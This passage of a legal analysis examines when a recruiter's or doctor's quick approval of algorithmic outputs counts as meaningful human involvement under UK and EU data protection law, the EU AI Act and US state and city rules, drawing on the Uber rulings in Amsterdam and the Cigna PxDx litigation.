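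A different argument is that missing one shortlist is not serious enough to count. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, accepts that intermediate outputs can be decisions when they materially shape what follows, and would consider a series of automated steps together if their combined effect is serious. But Mike places non-selection in a single transaction below the threshold, unlike an assessment that changes someone's standing and future opportunities. An employer could argue that a rejected job application is only non-selection in a single transaction. The ICO would not accept that, and the GDPR's reference to e-recruiting makes the argument difficult in the EU too. Mike's distinction is more useful for identifying more serious cases, such as a recruitment platform that keeps a low score and applies it to the next ten vacancies.

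Section 6 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 lets UK courts consider the SCHUFA judgment where relevant but does not require them to follow it, because the CJEU made the ruling after the end of 2020. A UK judge might be more willing to call a score a decision now that, under the 2025 Act, doing so usually means extra duties instead of a ban. But the judge might also reason that Parliament rewrote the article after SCHUFA and could have mentioned scores if it had wanted to include them.

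### A knock-out question about a licence

Suppose a haulage firm asks applicants whether they have a lorry licence and automatically rejects everyone who answers no. This is a "kill question", which the ICO treats as a human rule even when it concerns a required qualification. A reviewer would have little to add, because the firm cannot lawfully let an unlicensed person drive its lorries.

The applicant's best reply is that the Act does not say this. The test in Article 22A is human involvement, and the software does not have to evaluate anyone. The article also requires considering how far a decision rests on profiling, which suggests that some decisions qualify with little or no profiling. Davis and Schwemer make a similar point about the EU article, which in principle covers automated processing other than profiling. Human involvement could also matter in practice, because someone who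 passed the test last week and is waiting for the licence might answer no, and a recruiter reading the form would probably phone them.

The employer still has the better case here, because the human decision to require a licence settles the outcome for everyone who lacks one. That case would be much weaker if the software inferred from a CV whether the applicant had a licence, because the inference can be wrong in ways that nobody chose. A question such as "Do you have strong leadership experience?" is also doubtful, even if the only possible answers are yes and no, because applicants must judge themselves against a standard that the employer has not defined.

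### A full ranking read down to place 50

In this case the tool ranks all 1,000 applicants and rejects nobody. The recruiter reads carefully from the top and stops after the 50th because the interview slots are full. The recruiter then rejects the other 950.

An employer could fairly say that a person made every choice, including when to stop reading. Recruiters left some CVs unread long before they had software, and no applicant has a right to have their CV read. If the first 50 candidates are all good enough, reading further would only find more good candidates than the firm can interview.

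The ICO gives a worked example with nearly the same facts, in which managers interview the highest-ranked candidates and manually reject the others without considering every application. It concludes that those rejections are solely automated. Rejecting the candidates manually makes no difference, because the managers add nothing to the ranking.

This differs from the old practice in how the pile is ordered. If the recruiter had read applications in the order they arrived, the 950 would still be unread, but no software would have evaluated them. On the ICO's definition, there would probably be no automated decision, only a rather arbitrary human one. Oddly, applicants rejected by lottery therefore get less protection under these rules than applicants rejected on a fairly accurate score. This is because the rules address the risks of judging people by automated means, and a lottery involves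 no such judgment. The ICO's conclusion therefore seems right for the 950, while the 50 have had a proper human review.

### Rejected files that nobody opens

Suppose the recruiter can open any of the 950 files, has the training and authority to reinstate anyone, and never does. The employer would argue that this is informed trust. A recruiter who knows that the tool has performed well on past vacancies may reasonably spend the time on other work, and can change that policy at any time. Unlike someone whose manager has ordered them to accept the list, this recruiter has real power to intervene.

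But the test under Article 22A is involvement in taking the decision, and a recruiter who has never used a power to intervene has not been involved through it. Deciding to trust the tool in general might justify using it openly for automated rejections, with safeguards. But it does not show that anyone considered a particular applicant, or even glanced at them, as happened with the red candidates in the ICO's example.

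The employer can strengthen its case by showing that the recruiter did not need to open the files. If the job is for a surgeon and the table lists each applicant's qualifications, a recruiter who reads "no medical degree" and rejects the applicant has considered all the relevant evidence, in perhaps two seconds. The number of files opened is therefore an imperfect measure of whether the recruiter considered the evidence. It is a much better measure when the table shows only a name and a grade, because a recruiter who does not open the file then sees only the tool's conclusion.

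### Two people added from below the line

Finally, suppose the recruiter approves the 50 and adds two applicants whom the tool had ranked lower. This is the employer's best evidence so far that the recruiter was not just rubber-stamping. It shows that the recruiter could find applicants below the cutoff, had the authority to add them and was willing to disagree with the software.

However, it proves this for only two people. What it shows about the other 948 depends on how the recruiter found those two. If a colleague recommended them, the recruiter may have opened only two files. If the recruiter opened 40 files and reinstated two, a human also decided on the other 38, but not on the remaining 910. If the additions came from personal contacts, the process also has a fairness problem, since applicants who knew someone at the firm would be the most likely to get a second look.

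Under SCHUFA, adding two candidates does little to help the employer. The CJEU treated the credit score as decisive even though it led to refusal only in "almost all cases", and here 948 of the 950 people below the line (99.8%) are still rejected. The employer would have a stronger argument if it showed that the recruiter had looked at all 950 and found only two worth adding, because the low number of changes would then be consistent with a proper review.

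## How European Union and United States rules draw the line

Article 22 of the GDPR still depends on the word "solely". It doesn't contain the word "meaningful", but European regulators had used that word to explain it for years before the UK put it into a statute in 2025. American laws on hiring software mostly define how much influence a tool must have before the law covers it. A ten-minute review can therefore take an employer outside one law and make no difference under another.

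### Article 22 and token involvement

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An EU employer whose review turns out to be rubber-stamping needs one of the article's three exceptions, even if it adds safeguards. The exceptions are contractual necessity, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Most UK employers now need only add safeguards.

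The contract exception could plausibly apply to shortlisting. In their joint guidelines on Article 22, finalised in February 2018, the EU's data protection regulators accepted that a popular employer receiving tens of thousands of applications for a job might need fully automated sifting to reach a shortlist. An employer with 1,000 applicants would find this harder to argue, because two people spending five minutes on each application could read them all in about a week.

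The guidelines also cover employers who claim that a person made the decision. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes them in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). An organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people, without any actual influence on the result, does not provide meaningful oversight.

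Most of the ICO's criteria are recognisable in the guidelines, which is unsurprising because the UK was still an EU member when the regulators wrote them. The guidelines don't explain how to tell whether a reviewer had an influence. A recruiter who approves all 50 names may have agreed with every one or looked at none, and the list is the same either way. In 2023, researchers quoted by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens complained that the few court precedents did not make "meaningful" any easier to define. One of those precedents came from Amsterdam that spring.

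### Uber's fraud reviewers and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola Cabs, another ride-hailing company. In the most relevant case, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them that the decision was final.

Uber argued that its staff had made these decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's note on the case, the company said that its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and that two members of its operational risk team then confirmed or ruled out fraud. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's information before deciding. The two also had to agree, according to another law firm's account, De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making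 Uber*. The district court, which heard the case first, accepted in 2021 that this was meaningful human involvement.

On paper, this review was far better than the ten-minute one in the example. Two people looked at one driver at a time, with other evidence available and the power to say no. But the appeal court overturned the district court on this point, and three of the four drivers won.

Uber did not provide enough evidence to show that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". It had not explained how its staff had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that it had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release from the group that brought the cases, quotes the court as finding that Uber had also failed to make clear the qualifications and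 level of knowledge of the reviewers, who worked in Kraków. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

WageIndicator's summary also reports that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention. This is probably a mistake, because it contradicts the summary's own account of the reasoning and everyone else's account of the result.

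The court found that Uber had not proved that the staff in Kraków investigated each driver before clicking "confirm", but it did not find that they had clicked without looking. In practice, the ruling puts the burden of proof on the company. An employer in the 1,000-applicant example would have the same difficulty if its only evidence were its written procedure and the time of the recruiter's click.

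The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber said it had interviewed the driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed it. The court thought this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. This is a fairly low standard, since an interviewer may have decided beforehand. But a conversation can bring out facts the software never had, and it leaves evidence a court can check.

Recruiters don't have to interview 1,000 people, because job applicants have already given their side in the application. Uber was accusing drivers of fraud, and a driver accused of taking a detour may be the only person who knows that the road was closed. In hiring, the closer equivalent of hearing the driver is reading what the applicant wrote, and a recruiter who looks only at the grades hasn't done that.

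In the other two cases, drivers had asked for access to their personal data, six from Uber and three from Ola. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the processes that the court treated as automated decisions across the three rulings, including assigning rides, calculating prices and producing "fraud probability scores". A single fare matters little, but the court considered Uber's pricing system as a whole and saw a series of decisions that together determined a driver's income. The same reasoning could cover a recruitment platform that reuses a low score for one vacancy after another.

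Much of the litigation was about explanations. Metikoš (2023), in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, notes that the court limited the right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions, so the interviewed driver got no explanation. Metikoš thinks the court read the GDPR too narrowly, because people also have an interest in an explanation when a person decides with crucial help from an algorithm, and because the Austrian regulator had ordered one in such a case in 2020. The Dutch court's reading gives companies a strong reason to claim that a person decided.

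Uber continued to make that claim. In October 2023, the district court found that the company still hadn't complied with the order to explain the dismissals of two of the drivers. According to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had supplied more information about its human review but none about the profiling or the factors behind it. The penalties had reached €584,000 and were growing by €4,000 a day.

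### The Dutch regulator's guidance

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes a four-part framework. In the consultation draft, the parts were the human, technology and design, process, and governance. The regulator wrote the draft mostly as questions for the people who design reviews and stressed that it was not a checklist.

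The regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warned in a press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the decision. The employer is therefore responsible for how many cases each reviewer handles. If an employer gives a recruiter ten minutes for 1,000 applicants, even a conscientious recruiter cannot review them properly.

The draft covers the interface in unusual detail for a data protection document, with separate headings for the amount of data on the screen, the order in which reviewers see it, whether they see it in context, and the effect of routine. Order matters in recruitment because a recruiter who sorts the table by grade, as Workday suggests, sees the tool's grade for each candidate before reading anything about them.

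In one of the draft's examples, an algorithm infers leadership qualities from an applicant's writing style and gives the applicant a 9. The assessor interviews the applicant and thinks they lack those qualities, but starts to doubt this judgment because an impression is harder to explain than a number. The assessor can still end up following the score, despite having met the applicant and having relevant experience and perhaps full authority.

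The regulator also asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, and whether they can get it if they don't. Reviewers should be able to decide that something the algorithm ignored is relevant. If they can't, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns, the decision may still count as solely automated. In another example, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the assessor sees in the diary that the worker had a dentist's appointment. Rechecking the clocking-in times alone would not have shown this.

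This is a more useful idea than a minimum review time. Recruiters who see only the same 50 grades as the software have little to check its shortlist against. The draft says some factors suit an algorithm, such as a required number of years' experience, while others, such as the quality of a cover letter, generally need a human. It also acknowledges that people have biases and that more human discretion isn't always better.

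In another example, an insurance intermediary tells both the algorithm's designers and the human assessors not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. The regulator uses this example to show how an organisation's interests can interfere with meaningful intervention. An instruction to "just take the top fifty" would have the same effect in hiring.

According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025), the draft also suggested tracking how often reviewers reject the output and testing whether they catch deliberate errors. Either measure would have given Uber evidence about its human review to present to the Amsterdam court.

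### The €825 million fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and for not telling drivers enough about automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, summarises the findings in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's system had deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently if ratings stayed low. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Board says the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022.

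Uber's €825m fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*. Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

Despite its size, the case gives limited guidance on quick approvals. CNIL, the French regulator, which worked on the investigation, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations counted as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". There was no reviewer, so nobody had to decide whether a review was thorough enough. An employer whose recruiter spent ten minutes on a shortlist can fairly say that its situation is different.

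Uber disputes some of the facts. According to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026), Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations. Gore-Langton reports a slightly different claim, that Uber no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. Uber also said its current policies include human review. If the appeal depends on whether people were involved in some of these decisions, the courts may have to consider the quality of that involvement after all.

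The fine bears more directly on employers whose software emails a rejection to everyone below a pass mark. Those applicants are in much the same position as the drivers, since no person acts before the decision takes effect. The regulator treated even temporary deactivation as significant, because a driver earns nothing through Uber while blocked.

### Joint enforcement on candidate screening in 2027

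On 11 November 2026, the European Data Protection Board chose automated decision-making in recruitment as the subject of its next coordinated enforcement action, in which national authorities examine the same issue at the same time. *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy* includes the announcement. The authorities will concentrate on automated candidate screening tools, whether or not they use AI, and will enforce the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access.

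Authorities join voluntarily, and the action will start in 2027. Employers will almost certainly answer that a recruiter approves every shortlist, so the authorities will need to decide which approvals count, and they may not all agree. The Dutch authority has detailed guidance to apply, but others may have little beyond the 2018 guidelines.

### The AI Act's duty to oversee

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products and sets extra duties for high-risk ones. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The Act exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence decisions, but never those that profile people. A tool that scores applicants therefore remains high-risk however carefully a recruiter checks its scores.

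Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly about design. The company that makes the tool must build it so that people can oversee it effectively, in order to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

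Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the tool to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An employer couldn't meet this duty by assigning approval to whichever recruiter is free.

The list of qualities resembles the tests for meaningful involvement, but an employer meets those tests to show that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply. The AI Act requires oversight whether a person or the system made the decision. If the recruiter in the example rubber-stamps the list because nobody trained them, the employer has broken Article 26 and may also have made 950 solely automated decisions.

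An employer can also pass one test and fail the other. If a well-trained specialist monitors the tool, checks samples every week and can switch it off, but looks at hardly any individual applicants, that could be good oversight under the AI Act, while most of the rejections would remain solely automated under the GDPR. If instead a recruiter who has never heard of automation bias reads all 1,000 applications and forms a view on each, the recruiter has made the decisions, but the employer has not met Article 26 of the AI Act.

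None of this binds employers yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 in an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU adopted the regulation on 8 July 2026 and it took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

The delay may last much longer for some tools. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that systems already on the market before December 2027 fall under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A private employer might therefore use a 2026 screening tool for years without these duties. But vendors update their products often, so people will probably disagree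 about which updates are substantial.

### The proposal to reword Article 22

The European Commission presented the AI omnibus in November 2025 alongside a separate proposal to amend the GDPR. The GDPR proposal would turn Article 22 from a right with exceptions into a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

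That would help employers who want to automate openly, because the objection that a human could have done the reading would no longer be enough on its own. It would do little to settle what counts as human review, since the proposal keeps the word "solely". The July regulation did not change Article 22, and in November the Board was still preparing to enforce the existing right, so employers should work from the current text.

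### New York City: "substantially assist or replace"

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22. A few states and cities regulate hiring software, and they consider the human's role when defining which tools their rules cover.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to have covered tools audited for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. It covers a tool that issues a score, classification or recommendation if the employer uses this "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In ordinary English, "assist" would catch almost any shortlisting tool. "Substantially" narrows it, and the city's consumer and worker protection department narrowed it much further in its rules. There, the phrase applies only if the employer:

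- relies solely on the tool's output and considers nothing else
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment

This test depends on how much weight the score carries, not on how carefully the recruiter reviews candidates. A recruiter who spends an hour on each candidate is still using a covered tool if the score counts for more than any other factor, while one who spends ten seconds giving equal weight to a score, a degree and a job title is not. In the example, the tool is covered for the 950 because only the score separated them from the 50. The employer might reply that its recruiter also considered CVs, but that can only be true of the CVs the recruiter opened.

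Nobody outside the company can see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, and the employer is the first to judge whether the law applies. Few employers seem to have decided that it does. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The 373 employers without an audit report didn't necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have concluded that their recruiters' discretion put them outside the definition. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because an outsider can't distinguish an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law. But an audit rate below 5% is hard to reconcile with how common these tools are, and the definition makes it easy for an employer to decide that a human is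 really making the decisions.

The city's own checks were not much better at detecting non-compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### California: what a human reviewer has to do

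California's privacy regulator has written the most specific American definition of human involvement. Its regulations cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". California defines the second phrase, which resembles New York's wording, as using the output to make a decision "without human involvement". A tool therefore falls outside the rules if a person was properly involved, even if the decision relied heavily on the tool's score.

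Proper involvement requires three things of the reviewer. They must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. They must "review and analyze" the output along with any other relevant information. And they must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The ICO's criteria are similar, but California's wording is stricter in one respect. The ICO's five criteria come under "should", whereas in California a reviewer who lacks any of the three qualities does not count as human involvement. The recruiter in the example would find the second part hardest to meet, because it requires the reviewer to "analyze" the output and consider other relevant information, which plainly includes CVs. Twelve seconds a name leaves little time for that, and the recruiter did no analysis for the 950.

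The regulator's earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, for instance by supplying a key factor, but the regulator dropped this in 2025 after businesses objected. Parliament made a similar choice when it left "predominantly" automated decisions out of the UK Act. Under the narrower California rule, employers have a reason to review properly, because doing so lets them avoid these particular duties, but they can also avoid them by persuading themselves that a weak review is a proper one.

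The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026 and apply to businesses above certain size thresholds. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. Human review doesn't exempt a tool from California's separate employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025. Those rules cover systems that merely facilitate a human decision, so an employer with an excellent reviewer still has to make sure that its tool doesn't discriminate.

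### Colorado: influence on the decision

Colorado changed its 2024 AI act before applying it. The original act covered systems that make a consequential decision or are "a substantial factor" in making one. It defined a substantial factor as something generated by an AI system that assisted in the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. This was much broader than New York's rule, because a score can be capable of changing the result without outweighing everything else.

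The legislature postponed the act to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law drops much of the old one, including the general duty of developers and employers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It covers automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision, such as one about employment.

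"Materially influence" is probably the hardest of these phrases for an employer to avoid through human review. A recruiter who carefully reads the top 50 applications has still relied on the ranking to choose those 50. Even a recruiter who opens all 1,000 files may be influenced by the grade beside each name. To fall outside the definition, an employer would have to show that the tool made no real difference, and it would then have had little reason to buy it.

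Under Colorado's approach, people can seek human review after an adverse decision. This avoids much of the argument about whether a click was meaningful review, because the employer has duties either way. The drawback is that a careful employer gets no credit at this stage and has to send the same notices as one that approves every list unread.

### The example under each test

The answers below assume that the recruiter in the example looked mainly at grades, opened a few of the 50 shortlisted CVs and none of the other 950, had the authority to change the list, and approved it before the rejection emails went out. They also assume that each law covers an employer of this size in this location.

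| Law | What decides the matter | The 50 on the list | The 950 left off |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Whether human involvement in the decision was meaningful | Doubtful, except perhaps where the recruiter read the CV | Solely automated on the ICO's approach; allowed with safeguards, unless special category data is used |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the decision rested solely on automated processing | Doubtful, and the employer would need evidence of real review; being shortlisted may not be a significant effect | Probably solely automated, and banned unless an exception applies |
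| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from 2 December 2027) | Whether the tool is high-risk; the quality of review does not affect this | Covered; the recruiter needs competence, training, authority and support | Covered in the same way |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Whether the score was the only criterion, outweighed each of the others or overruled them | Covered if the grade counted most, which is likely here | Covered, because only the score kept them off the list |
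| California privacy regulations (compliance by 1 January 2027) | Whether a reviewer understood the output, analysed it with other relevant information and could change the decision | Human involvement is arguable for the few CVs opened and unlikely for the rest | No human involvement, so covered |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Whether the tool materially influenced the decision | Covered, and a more careful review would probably not change that | Covered |

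## What a short review time shows

Critics of quick approvals often start with the time the reviewer took. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Judging a candidate means considering the relevant information about that candidate.
- Considering that information takes some minimum time.
- This reviewer spent less time than that.
- So this reviewer did not judge the candidate.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but an employer can dispute all three. It might first argue that people often make decisions without considering the relevant information. Someone who signs a contract unread is usually bound by it, and a recruiter who approves a list unread is similarly responsible for it. But the recruiter can be responsible for the list without having judged it. The ICO expects reviewers to take the relevant data into account, and California requires them to analyse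 it, so under these tests the employer has to show more than that someone approved the list.

### What ten minutes rules out

In the example, the recruiter had an average of 12 seconds for each name on the shortlist. At two minutes per file, reading the 50 shortlisted files would have taken 100 minutes, and reading all 1,000 would have taken over 33 hours.

Ten minutes across 1,000 applicants averages 0.6 seconds each, which is too short to read a CV, so the recruiter did not review everyone. Ten minutes is enough to review five applicants at two minutes a file, or 100 at six seconds a file, which is about as fast as anyone says recruiters screen CVs. Even at the speed most favourable to the employer, the recruiter did not look at 900 or more of the applicants.

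The review time alone doesn't show which 900 applicants these were. A recruiter working from a table sorted by grade probably started at the top, but to prove that nobody opened their file, an applicant needs a record of which files the recruiter opened.

A logged review time of ten minutes also shows little about how the recruiter reviewed the 50 names on the list. The recruiter may have spent 12 seconds on each name, or nine minutes on four doubtful candidates and one minute on the other 46. The recruiter may even have approved the list after five seconds and then answered emails with the page still open. The log could also understate the review time, for instance if the recruiter had read the CVs on paper the day before.

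### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Published logs of review times are hard to find for hiring or public administration. The best-known figures come from American health insurance, where many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest US insurers. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment through one system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

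In Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), software compares the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags the claim if the diagnosis is not on Cigna's list for that procedure. A doctor then signs off on the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", which is 0.2 seconds per claim. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

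One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, according to the same records. Working full time on nothing else, the doctor would have had about ten seconds for each. That is enough time to compare two codes but not to read a medical file, so the argument doesn't depend on the 1.2-second average. ProPublica cites court testimony that a medical director at Aetna, another insurer, could rule on 10,000 cases a year. That would give a full-time doctor about 12 minutes per case.

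Cigna disputes this account and has called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a public reply, it says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and simply matches codes, without any AI. Cigna says medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. The 94% figure is a fair response to the idea that the system rejects most claims, but it doesn't measure how well doctors reviewed the other 6%.

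Cigna's lawyers went further in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by patients. They called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. They also said that doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. If so, the doctors mostly considered information that the software had already compared.

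The patients sued in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, let part of their case continue. Their insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. The judge found that this requirement could not mean letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Under California law, only a licensed health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The judge reasoned that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

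The judge therefore accepted a version of the argument from speed, but had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, including the 1.2 seconds. The order helps show what would follow if the doctors were that fast, but it does not establish that they were. The judge also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits and found that Cigna had not used PxDx on three of the six patients' claims.

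That question is unlikely to reach trial soon. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the parties filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties asked for until March 2027 to argue whether the case can proceed as a class action. The judge had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. Another group of patients is suing Cigna in Connecticut over PxDx.

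### What reviewers find when they take longer

Cigna's doctors spent far longer on other kinds of cases. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a monthly dashboard that gave each type of task a "handle time". In early 2022, the handle time for a request to approve treatment in advance was four minutes, 200 times the reported average for PxDx. Cigna said handle times were the average time its doctors took, but Debby Day, a former medical director, and others said they were the maximum.

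Day worked more slowly than most of her colleagues and said she found mistakes in the files nurses had prepared. One file listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. In another, the nurse recommended denying a neck scan for a patient with a hip injury. According to Day, a doctor in a hurry could paste in the nurse's wording and move on, which people at Cigna called "click and close". Cigna said it did not know the term and did not allow doctors to rubber-stamp denials. It described Day as a disgruntled former employee.

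If Day's account is right, it supports the premise that a proper review takes some minimum time. A doctor can't find out that a file names the wrong body part without comparing the recommendation with the patient's records. Similarly, a hiring tool might misread the dates on a CV and report a five-year gap in employment, and a recruiter would notice the error only by opening the CV.

A very short review time can show that nobody read a file, but extra time doesn't guarantee a better decision. Cigna used PxDx to refuse payment for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. That doctor had apparently looked at the records but still didn't recognize why the test was needed. An outside reviewer later read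 his medical record and found the test justified.

### Recruiters skimmed CVs before AI

The best objection to the argument from speed is that recruiters were skimming CVs in seconds long before they had AI. Applicants complained about it, but nobody said that humans hadn't made the decisions. It seems odd to say that 12 seconds is too short now if six seconds used to be enough.

The six-second figure comes from *Keeping an eye on recruiter behavior* (2012), a study by the American job site TheLadders, which tracked the eye movements of 30 professional recruiters over ten weeks. The study reported that they took about six seconds to make an initial "fit/no fit" decision on a CV, although recruiters in earlier research had said they spent as much as four to five minutes. The recruiters in the TheLadders study spent almost 80% of their review time on six pieces of information and otherwise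 did little more than scan for keywords.

The other figure people often cite, 7.4 seconds, comes from the same company's *Eye-Tracking Study* (Ladders, 2018). The figure seems to come from a stage in which recruiters sorted a stack of CVs without knowing they were being timed. Ladders used eye-tracking in a separate stage, to see what recruiters looked at. It does not say how many recruiters took part.

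Neither figure is very reliable. TheLadders sold a CV-rewriting service. Its 2012 study found that recruiters much preferred professionally rewritten CVs, advised jobseekers to pay for a rewrite, and ended with a link to the service. Both figures also cover only the first sift, not everything a recruiter does before inviting someone to an interview. It is still believable that recruiters often reject people within seconds and overestimate how long they take.

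The usual reply is that when recruiters skimmed a pile of unsorted CVs, the skim produced the shortlist and so decided, however badly, who got an interview. In our example, the same 50 names would appear in the same order without the recruiter, so skimming the list may change nothing.

A recruiter who reads all 50 CVs closely and agrees with every choice also changes nothing, so an unchanged shortlist does not by itself show that the review was inadequate. A more useful question is whether the recruiter would have removed a plainly unsuitable candidate if the tool had included one. Review time is only indirect evidence of that, and the share of errors deliberately planted in shortlists that a reviewer catches would be much better evidence.

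The objection is partly right about the 50. Suppose the recruiter looked at each CV for 12 seconds and was ready to drop any that looked wrong. That is twice as long as recruiters spent on each CV in the 2012 study, with the same kind of material. If those recruiters made human decisions, this one seems to have done so too, although the grade beside each name may have influenced the choices. The decisions may well be poor, but the test in Article 22A is whether a human was meaningfully involved, not whether the human chose well. The objection is much weaker if the recruiter spent the 12 seconds looking at the grades, because the recruiters in the study looked at CVs.

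An employer can't rely on the tradition of skimming for the 950 unless it skims their CVs too, which would take 95 minutes at six seconds each. That would give everyone roughly the treatment they might have had in 2012. The ICO might still not accept this as meaningful review, since it decided that a manager who only glanced at red-rated candidates had rubber-stamped their rejections.

### Easy cases and experienced reviewers

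The minimum time for a meaningful review depends on the case. A recruiter, for example, can see in a moment that an applicant for a surgeon's job has no medical degree. Cigna defends PxDx in a similar way. It says that more than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test, and a doctor could presumably confirm within seconds that a bill contains none of them.

This is a good defence if the code is all that matters, but then the doctor only repeats a comparison the software has already made, and it is unclear why the job needs a doctor. States require one because a patient's circumstances can matter too, as they did for van Terheyden. His claim was easy for anyone who read only the codes, but the outside reviewer who read his record reached the opposite conclusion.

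Recruiters can make the same mistake with a candidate graded D, whose rejection may look easy only because nobody has opened the application.

Experience also makes reviewers faster. Someone who has hired accountants for twenty years may see almost at once that a CV contains no accounting work, so an employer can fairly say that a review time too short for a new colleague is enough for the expert. But experience only helps reviewers who look at the CV. It may also make them faster without making them more accurate, because recruiters seldom find out how the people they rejected would have done in the job.

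### A fixed minimum time

Neither the ICO's draft criteria nor California's definition of human involvement includes a minimum review time. The judge in the Cigna case thought 1.2 seconds was too short for oversight but did not say how long would be enough.

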